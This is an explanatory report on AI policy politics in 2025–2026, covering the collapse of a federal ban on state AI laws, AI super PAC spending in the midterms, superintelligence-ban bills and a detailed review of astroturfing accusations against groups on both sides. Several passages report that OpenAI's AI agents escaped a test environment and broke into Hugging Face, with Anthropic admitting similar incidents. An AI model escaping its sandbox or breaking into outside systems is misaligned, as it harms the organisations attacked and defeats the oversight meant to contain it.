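AI safety groups had campaigned against the clause, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson led. But most of the pressure came from organizations that existed long before AI safety became a political cause:

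- **State officials.** Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, and so did 260 state legislators, who came from all 50 states. Seventeen Republican governors asked Senate leaders to drop the clause.
- **Child-safety groups.** Common Sense Media and parents' organizations warned that the ban would block state laws on social media and chatbots.
- **Unions.** The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed the ban because states were writing rules on automated hiring, workplace surveillance and driverless trucks. Musicians and actors wanted to keep state laws that protected their voices and faces.
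- **Religious conservatives.** They took part mainly through policy groups such as the Institute for Family Studies, which commissioned polling on the ban. Churches themselves were less prominent.

The state officials probably mattered most. A Republican senator could ignore a San Francisco nonprofit, but his own governor and attorney general were telling him that Congress was about to cancel the state's laws.

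The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians. She first agreed with Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter, on a five-year ban that exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Her allies objected that other wording in the compromise would still let companies escape those laws. She withdrew her support within about a day and proposed removing the clause altogether.

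The 99–1 count exaggerates how much senators disliked the ban. Once Blackburn defected, the ban was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. AI safety groups were also lucky that Cruz didn't word his exemptions better. Child-safety groups and musicians might have accepted better ones, and the ban would still have covered laws on catastrophic risk.

The clause's opponents needed only a simple majority to defeat it, and they did not have to agree on anything else. Congress left out another version of the ban later that year. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

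### The 2026 elections

Both sides of the AI debate then turned to elections, where money can more easily substitute for members. Super PACs mostly buy advertising, and neither Public First, which wants stricter rules, nor Leading the Future, which wants light ones, has members to knock on doors.

Public First's network says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two of its races still undecided. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own figures probably include state races and other costs.

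Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 percent, against 59 percent for Public First. The difference is weak evidence of which was more persuasive, because Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Crypto super PACs use the same method. Fairshake, the largest of these, boasted of winning 92 percent of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

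The races below had more doubt about the outcome, at least in the primary.

| Race | Main AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8 million against Alex Bores from Leading the Future; over $19 million for him from AI safety super PACs | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham from Leading the Future and a linked group | Graham lost |
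| California, Scott Wiener's House race | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Wiener won |
| North Carolina, Valerie Foushee's House primary | Over $1.6 million for Foushee from Public First | Foushee won |
| Colorado 8th District | About $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in the primary from another pro-regulation super PAC | Rutinel won |
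| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the Republican primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in November from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost in November |

Most of these figures come from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and from NDTV Profit. UA.News reported the transfer to Wiener's supporters.

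The New York primary is the best test of what money can do alone, because both sides spent so much. Bores, the author of the state's AI safety law, got 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39 percent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The result is not clearly a victory for those behind the $8 million attack on Bores, because Lasher had been the favorite all along. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him.

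Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national coverage and a lot of money from AI safety donors. But his polling deficit had already shrunk from nine points in April to four or less in May, before much of that money had been spent, so it is hard to attribute much to either side's advertising. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either group of AI companies, and he supported a national moratorium on building data centers.

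Leading the Future did little better at winning loyalty from the people it helped elect. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favor of the state AI rules that its funders oppose. NDTV Profit notes that access is still worth buying if a group mainly wants to stop legislation. A federal law must get through both chambers and past the president, so blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Public First needs its candidates to win and then build a majority, whereas a few dozen grateful legislators who don't care very much can be enough for Leading the Future.

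Public First called the November results a crushing blow to its opponents, but Democrats won nearly everywhere, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Wiener, running in San Francisco, would probably have won without the $3 million.

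Public First also had to pick sides in fights that had little to do with AI. Its money helped Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survive a challenge from the progressive Nida Allam. Six months later, progressives introduced the strictest AI bill of the year.

Voters turned out on AI without either network's help when the question was local. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3, according to Stan. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin campaigned on the subject. People who oppose a data center worry about their electricity bills, water and land, and may never have thought about human extinction. They have neighbors with the same complaint and a council meeting to attend, which under Olson's theory should make them far easier to organize than the beneficiaries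 of an AI treaty.

### The bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London put forward bills to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities across most tasks. ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, wrote the British bill and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. That month, *The Guardian* described ControlAI as funded by Jaan Tallinn.

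Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the American bill on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

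The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on September 8. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or get around human authorities. It would restrict "precursors", the resources developers might use to build such a system. Both bills would commit their governments to seeking an international ban.

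ControlAI got this far with a small staff and a clear request, mainly by talking to politicians. Leticia García Martínez, who worked there, wrote in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians in about six months, and that few of them knew much about the risks. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that it also shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both American parties. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that by mid-September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. Many membership organizations never win that much support in Parliament.

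Events helped the campaign a great deal. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had admitted to similar incidents. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. ControlAI had a text ready when politicians were looking for something to propose.

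The obstacle in both countries is a head of government who doesn't want the bill. Burnham's government said that a ban was not the right approach. Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. The second reading of Sobel's bill, its first real debate, was set for November 13.

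Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Sanders and Casar want their bill to be a priority for Democrats, who won the House in November, but Trump can veto anything Congress passes. Another seventy briefings will not change the White House's position, but a large number of voters might, if Republicans feared losing them.

### Borrowing members through coalitions

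An organization without members can look for partners that have them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, is the most ambitious attempt so far. It calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, and more than 40 organizations have signed it, including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. The signatories also include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

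The teachers' union has about 1.8 million members and SAG-AFTRA about 160,000, but a union's officers can endorse a statement without asking the members, many of whom will never hear about it. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute has no members of its own, although the federation behind it represents around 15 million workers. The Congress of Christian Leaders is a network of clergy, not a denomination with lay members.

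To judge what an endorsement is worth, a politician can ask whether the partner has since written to its members about the issue, sent them to a hearing, or refused to endorse a candidate who voted the wrong way. SAG-AFTRA's members gave up their pay to strike for 118 days in 2023, partly for control over AI-made digital copies of themselves. Their union's signature on a declaration about human control of AI doesn't imply that they would strike over that issue.

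The partners also control their own mailing lists. PauseAI has to ask the union's leaders to email the 1.8 million teachers, and the leaders will weigh that request against everything else they want from their members that month.

Partners expect something in return, usually help with their own priorities:

| Partner | What it wants on AI | Where it may part ways with AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
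| American Federation of Teachers | Teachers' control over AI in classrooms, protection for children | It runs a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| SAG-AFTRA | Consent and pay for digital copies of performers | It could win this without any limit on more powerful AI |
| AFL-CIO | Bargaining rights over new technology, limits on workplace surveillance | Some of its unions build data centers |
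| Institute for Family Studies | Age limits and rules for AI companions | It disagrees with the unions on most other subjects |

AI safety groups can return some of this help with research, contacts and money, but most of all with attention to the union's own concerns. If they ask a union to take up extinction risk, they can hardly ignore layoffs. Some will resent the distraction. Others will worry that campaigning on jobs and chatbots will lose the support of Republicans, or of the technical experts who made the cause respectable.

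The unions' members don't agree among themselves either. AFL-CIO unions represent both teachers who want chatbots out of their classrooms and electricians with two years of work on a data center. The teachers might march for a pause in AI development that could get the electricians laid off.

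## Investigations: astroturfing claims on both sides of the AI debate

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign as the spontaneous work of ordinary citizens while hiding who sponsors it. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of it. Some accusers mean only that rich people pay for their opponents, which is true of both sides, but a campaign can live on a billionaire's money and be honest about it. Four questions help to separate the fake from the merely well funded:

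- Did the campaign hide its sponsor from the public or from the people it recruited?
- Did it pay or mislead the people who took part?
- Did the sponsor write the message?
- Do the participants control the group, for instance by electing its leaders?

Astroturfing requires a hidden sponsor. Whether organizers are paid, who wrote the text, and whether supporters have a vote also help show how much of the apparent support is real, but none of these settles a case alone. Unions pay organizers, petitioners write the text that others sign, and many respectable charities give their donors no vote. Hidden donors don't prove astroturfing either. Public First Action won't name the people whose money it passes to super PACs, but it presents itself as a political network led by two former members of Congress, not as a citizens' movement.

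Several of the accusers are partisan newsletters and others have a stake in the debate, so this section gives the most weight to records, published documents and what the accused groups have admitted.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

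Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the licensing rules that some of the network's experts favored would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from.

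Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that neither its funders nor its grantees were out to make money. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Both pointed out that other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that it valued ideological diversity.

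This was elite influence, not astroturfing, though the critics' worry about conflicts of interest was reasonable. Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website. It paid them as staff, and nobody produced a script they had to follow. The fellows did not run Horizon, but neither they nor Horizon claimed to speak for a popular movement.

The closest thing to concealment in the story was an email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. He sent several policy experts a licensing proposal, said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the experts to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the proposal wasn't final. Alstott lobbied quietly but didn't invent public support.

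### The claim that donors invented the opposition

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went much further in November 2025. According to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She called the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

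Weiss-Blatt is broadly right about the money, but she could trace it largely because the biggest funders publish their grants, and most of those grants paid for research, not publicity. Sacks needed evidence that the money had changed minds, and he cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent of Americans. But the polling company Ipsos had found nearly the same gap, 78 percent against 35, in a survey it published in January 2022, before ChatGPT and before donors had spent most of the billion dollars. Americans became slightly more optimistic afterwards.

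Open Philanthropy answered that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, rebutted the charge more effectively by pointing out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had bought public opinion, the public should share their fear of extinction.

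OpenAI pursued a similar suspicion in 2025, when it subpoenaed Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, and other small groups that objected to its plans to become a for-profit company. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary as saying she wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI suspected Elon Musk in particular, partly because the chair of a group called CANI lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the name came from their street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

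The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called such suggestions false and said Encode wanted OpenAI's mission to succeed. Encode's known backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but that was several years before Encode existed, so the connection is weak.

O'Leary does not seem to have made a stronger argument, which is that Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, was an early investor in Anthropic. He invested openly, though, and favors limits that could cost the company a great deal. Nothing suggests that he or Anthropic wrote Encode's arguments, or that Encode paid or deceived its volunteers.

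### Humans First

The astroturfing claim against Humans First is stronger. Oliver Zhang, the managing director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated the organization in California in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The center and Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, had begun discussing it the previous summer. Humans First started with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition and described itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader, led the right-wing coalition.

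That March the right-wing newsletter The Dossier accused Humans First of being a front for effective altruists. Its article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* pointed out that the Humans First website did not mention Zhang or Agarwal, and that nearly everyone on its early Instagram account worked for organizations close to effective altruism. Other evidence confirms the basic facts about the group's origin. Besides Transformer's account, Fox News Digital found employees of the Center for AI Safety in the incorporation records. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Humans First, confirmed in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that the center had incubated the group and given it an initial loan. He said Humans First would repay the loan from individual donations. It is unclear who has paid for the group since then.

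Allen told NBC News that he had been doing this for many years and that nobody could tell him what to say. The Center for AI Safety denied that effective altruists had used it to plant conservative activists, and wrote that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. The center rejected the effective altruist label but did not dispute the incubation. It had also accepted $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, so it shared a donor with effective altruism.

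The Dossier also alleged that the real aim was to censor what AI systems may say. It based this on the argument that the word "safety" has become elastic, and quoted no Humans First proposal for such censorship.

In April, Humans First announced that Kremer would chair it, that it would now work only with conservatives, and that its progressive staff would leave to form their own organization. The Dossier took this as an admission of astroturfing, arguing that members of a genuine movement would have revolted. A simpler explanation is that Humans First had no voting members who could revolt, so its leaders could change its politics with a press release. Their control of the group doesn't make Kremer insincere, as she had been campaigning against political elites since 2009.

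The critics then changed sides. In May, Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the conservative face of an effective altruist project, "witting or unwitting". By July, after Humans First had held a day of protests against data centers, critics were complaining that leftists were behind it. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organized one protest and a Green candidate another, and that some protesters in California had held signs against immigration enforcement. But the Humans First website named the Green chapter, so its involvement was not hidden, and the fact that local organizers had their own politics is, if anything, evidence against central coordination.

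Fox News apologized on air for a claim about who was fueling protests against data centers and admitted that there was "no evidence" for it, according to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog. The Townhall article also featured posts by the Innovation Council, which supports Trump's AI plan. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that backs the same agenda, does not disclose its donors.

Humans First kept quiet about its sponsor at first but admitted the connection within about two months. People who came to its first meetings may not have known who had set it up. There is no evidence that the group paid them, or that the Center for AI Safety wrote Allen's or Kremer's speeches.

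### Irreplaceable and its paid organizers

Irreplaceable is probably the progressive half of Humans First under a new name. It launched on August 28, 2026, with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, and Ornstein became one of its strategists. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* found that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said a day earlier that it came from the Center for AI Safety. *The Atlantic* had also reported that Ornstein was working for both organizations at once.

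Protos, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, objected most to the wages. Irreplaceable was offering organizers $2,000 a week, equivalent to $104,000 a year. Each would look after about a dozen campuses and help prepare walkouts at more than 100 colleges on October 20. Irreplaceable's privacy page mentioned an Education Fund and an Action Fund, but its public pages named no donors. The Center for AI Safety is the obvious candidate for funder, since it started the group, but nobody has published a grant record proving it.

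Protos quoted a skeptic who called this astroturfing, but it printed no reply from Irreplaceable. The skeptic is wrong about the wages, because paying organizers is ordinary, and the campaign for Obama's health care law relied on it. Paying students to walk out would be different, but Protos found no sign of that. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, did report flyers at the University of North Carolina that offered students $30 and a ready-made sign to protest against Sam Altman. Nobody answered the phone number on the flyers. They could have come from an activist group, a prankster or someone who wanted to discredit the protesters, and nothing connects them to Irreplaceable.

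The secrecy about donors is a fairer complaint. Irreplaceable's sign-up page for students, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, called for "the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs". People asked to join on that basis might reasonably want to know who is paying. The page listed 22 partners, including National Nurses United, a union, and Public Citizen, a consumer group. These organizations existed long before Irreplaceable, so they are not fronts, though endorsing the walkout required little of them. Students could host their own walkout, but the demand to freeze AI was already set.

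The Center for AI Safety can disclose its role in a campaign when it wants to. In October it supported Team Human, a campaign by popular video creators for an international slowdown, and announced its support in a press release. Visitors to Team Human's *#TeamHuman* page sign a prewritten statement, with a notice beside the button that the center will deliver their signatures to lawmakers. Irreplaceable could have disclosed its sponsor in the same way.

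Other safety groups pay creators directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. ControlAI spoke openly about paying creators, but whether viewers knew depends on how clearly the creator labeled each video.

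### The Stanford Review's account of the slowdown campaign

On October 29, 2026, The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its article begins with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Within about a week of the break-in's disclosure, members of Congress had introduced two bills and 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a slowdown in automated AI development. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation in August. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and four days later Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

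The Review then traced many of the people involved to effective altruism through old forum accounts, former employers, marriages and even an ex-girlfriend. Many of these ties are real, and the field is small enough that most of its leading figures know each other. But knowing someone is different from taking orders from them, and several links in the Review's chain are wrong or weak:

- It claims that Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. He does supply the fund's money. At the institute he is one of several co-founders, along with Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, whom the Pro-Human AI Coalition lists in that role on its website. Tegmark and Aguirre have run the institute, and its largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin.
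- It connects Steven Adler, who leads one of the two nonprofits that supported the letter, to Anthropic because he gave to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy, which gets most of its money from Public First Action. But that money can't be Anthropic's, because of the restriction on its gifts.
- It connects Adler's colleague Page Hedley to Bankman-Fried because Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Hedley held that job from 2024, more than a year after the fund collapsed.
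- It counts Adler's work for the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism. The institute exists to promote technological progress, which makes it an odd training ground for someone plotting a slowdown. Adler and Hedley had both also worked at OpenAI, a more direct reason for them to have views about it, and the Review leaves this out.

The Review's best evidence concerns Coxon. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Within 15 minutes, Encode's Nathan Calvin and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had reposted the announcement. Coxon had clearly prepared it, and Calvin and Kokotajlo probably knew it was coming. But people who resign in protest often brief a newspaper first, and that doesn't make the protest insincere. Nobody could have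 planned the event that started it all, since OpenAI's own agents caused it.

The newsletter Obsolete had already mocked such theories in September, arguing that if an astroturf campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. The argument is weak because the size of an audience doesn't show who arranged the message.

The letter's organizers disclosed support from Encode and from Adler's group, Guidelight AI Standards. The signatories were employees of the companies they wanted to slow down, and the Review offers no evidence that anyone paid or misled them. They signed a prepared text, as is usual for open letters, and there was no organization for them to control. The Review includes no reply from anyone it accuses. It concedes that the slowdown proposals might reduce the risk of catastrophe.

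### Build American AI's 500,000 sign-ups

Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer checked Google's and Meta's advertising records for its article *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* and found that Build American AI had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements that collected sign-ups. The advertisements had drawn 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026. If they produced nearly all of the names, as Transformer thinks likely, each name cost $1.00 to $1.20 and around one view in 20 to 25 led to a sign-up. Leading the Future later put the list at close to a million.

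The advertisements asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and to leave their contact details. Some suggested that Build American AI wanted stricter rules, with lines such as "Congress must act now". Others openly opposed separate state laws, which is closer to what the group does. Apart from a privacy policy, the only mention of regulation that Transformer found on the group's website was a form letter asking legislators to remove unnecessary rules, so someone who signed up hoping for tougher rules could have sent a letter asking for the opposite.

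Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the list "vaporware", though he is hardly neutral, since his own network campaigns against "Big Tech" with Anthropic's money. Transformer accepted that many of the people on the list were probably real, in which case they are supporters rather than members.

A list like this can still be useful. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had earlier created Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates, set up local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Few of the people who signed up became organizers, but the industry could talk about "crypto voters" instead of a few executives, and politicians found that harder to dismiss. Chris Lehane, often credited with that strategy, is now OpenAI's head of global affairs.

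Build American AI also does not disclose most of its funding. In August 2026 it had about $50 million in hand and planned to promote data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Election filings through the end of 2025 show only $500,000 of its income.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* in May that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. She knew because they had offered her money too. According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI industry watchdog called the Midas Project, later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted violent imagery as if from an AI safety supporter.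 If they are right, this is the closest any of these cases comes to inventing citizens outright.

### The child-safety coalition founded by OpenAI's lawyers

OpenAI's coalition on child safety misled other organizations rather than individuals. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a large child-safety nonprofit, jointly announced their support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a California ballot measure that would have required age checks and banned advertising aimed at children (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI's support for the measure was therefore public from the beginning.

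A day earlier, three OpenAI lawyers had set up a committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, and OpenAI had pledged it $10 million. According to Mysterium VPN, a company blog that summarizes reporting by the San Francisco Standard, OpenAI's name did not appear on the coalition's homepage or membership page. In February the coalition told child-safety groups by email that Common Sense was sponsoring the initiative. It then put the ballot measure on hold and sought legislation instead. In March it asked groups to endorse a list of priorities, which the Standard described as "vague but fairly uncontroversial", according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

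Some groups endorsed the list without knowing that OpenAI had founded and funded the coalition. At least two withdrew when they found out. One organizer told the Standard it was "a very grimy feeling", Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. Josh Golin, who runs the nonprofit Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's involvement beforehand and declined to join because he did not want the company to write its own rules for how it deals with children.

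Other groups opposed the measure on its merits. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined child-safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw it because they thought its protections were too narrow and would make it harder for families to sue.

OpenAI's best defense is that anyone who had followed the January announcement would have known it was involved, but that does not explain why the emails named only Common Sense. Wilkins quotes no explanation from the company. The groups were real, with their own members and reputations, but the coalition used their credibility to promote priorities they had not written and gave them no say beyond the choice to leave. Most of the details come from a single newspaper's investigation, though the withdrawals and the founders' jobs are specific claims that would have been easy to deny.

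### Acutus and its invented reporter

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and asked for written answers to some loaded questions. Calvin passed it to Johnston of the Midas Project, who wrote in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen almost certainly does not exist. Acutus had published 94 articles since late December without naming an editor or a writer. Johnston ran them through an AI-text detector, which classified 69 percent as entirely machine-written and only three articles as human.

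Such detectors make mistakes, so the site's own code is better evidence. Johnston found a form with a box for background that "the AI" should use when writing the story, a button that generated a draft, and references to an "AI interviewer". Timestamps showed that a typical article went through its editorial review in 44 seconds. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles even though automated reviewers had marked them as needing revision. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that Chen had written to PauseAI in February, and that Acutus later accused the movement of extremism.

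The question of who paid is harder. Johnston followed this chain:

1. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. The site also quoted him as an expert, and its articles often suited Novus's clients.
2. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client.
3. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.
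4. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of Leading the Future's main donors.

Each step is plausible, but a client list does not show what a client paid for. Only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI, and others promoted drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates. Novus could have built Acutus for several clients. Johnston also has a stake, since OpenAI subpoenaed his group in 2025.

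Leading the Future replied that it had not known about Acutus until the story appeared. It said that a vendor seemed to have used the site, and that it had ended its work with that vendor. This confirms a good part of Johnston's account, because Leading the Future acknowledged that somebody it paid was using Acutus. The reply doesn't establish whether anyone at Leading the Future asked for it.

The evidence against OpenAI itself is much weaker. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Brockman says he gave as a private citizen. But Obsolete reports that Lehane helped set up Leading the Future, and that in June the director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer journalist. OpenAI again denied funding the group. Even if the message was accurate,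 it would not show that OpenAI paid for Acutus. Futurism called the links between OpenAI and Acutus "not a smoking gun", and PauseAI's claim that the trail appears to lead back to OpenAI is too strong.

Acutus had little effect. It drew almost no readers, and by August it had published nothing since its exposure, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). It most harmed the experts who answered its questions thinking they were talking to a journalist.

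### Verdicts

The verdicts below cover only astroturfing, not whether rich people paid. Who did the investigating may also have skewed the record. The best reporting on the industry's front groups came from people close to the AI safety field, such as Johnston. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from Coefficient Giving, although Transformer also exposed the hidden donors behind Public First Action. Safety groups have mostly faced weaker investigators, so they may have secrets that better ones would find.

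| Accused | Hidden sponsor | Participants paid or misled | Sponsor's script | Participants in control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's fellows | No | Paid openly as staff | No evidence | No | Not shown |
| Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Mostly not | No evidence | No evidence | Varies by group | Not shown |
| Encode and CANI, as fronts for competitors | Not for Encode; unclear for CANI | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear | Not shown |
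| Humans First | At first | Perhaps misled at first | No evidence after the launch | Apparently not | Partly shown |
| Irreplaceable | Donors unnamed | Organizers paid; no evidence of paid protesters | Demand set centrally | Apparently not | Partly shown |
| The slowdown campaign in the Stanford Review | No | No evidence | Open letter with a prepared text | No organization to control | Not shown |
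| Build American AI's supporter list | Mostly | Some misleading advertisements | Yes | No | Shown |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Yes | Groups misled | Yes | No | Shown |
| Acutus, as fake journalism | Yes | Interviewees misled | Yes | No | Shown |
| Leading the Future's link to Acutus | Yes | As above | Unclear | No | Partly shown |
| OpenAI's link to Acutus | Alleged | As above | No evidence | No | Not shown |

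## Experiments and polls: trust, pressure on legislators and public concern

When reporters revealed that OpenAI had founded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, at least two of its endorsers withdrew. The news may also have hurt unconnected organizations, if reading about one front group makes people doubt other advocacy groups. Researchers have tested whether that happens, whether naming donors weakens an advertisement, and which protests impress politicians. None of these experiments was about AI. Most recorded what people said within minutes of reading or watching something, so they are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

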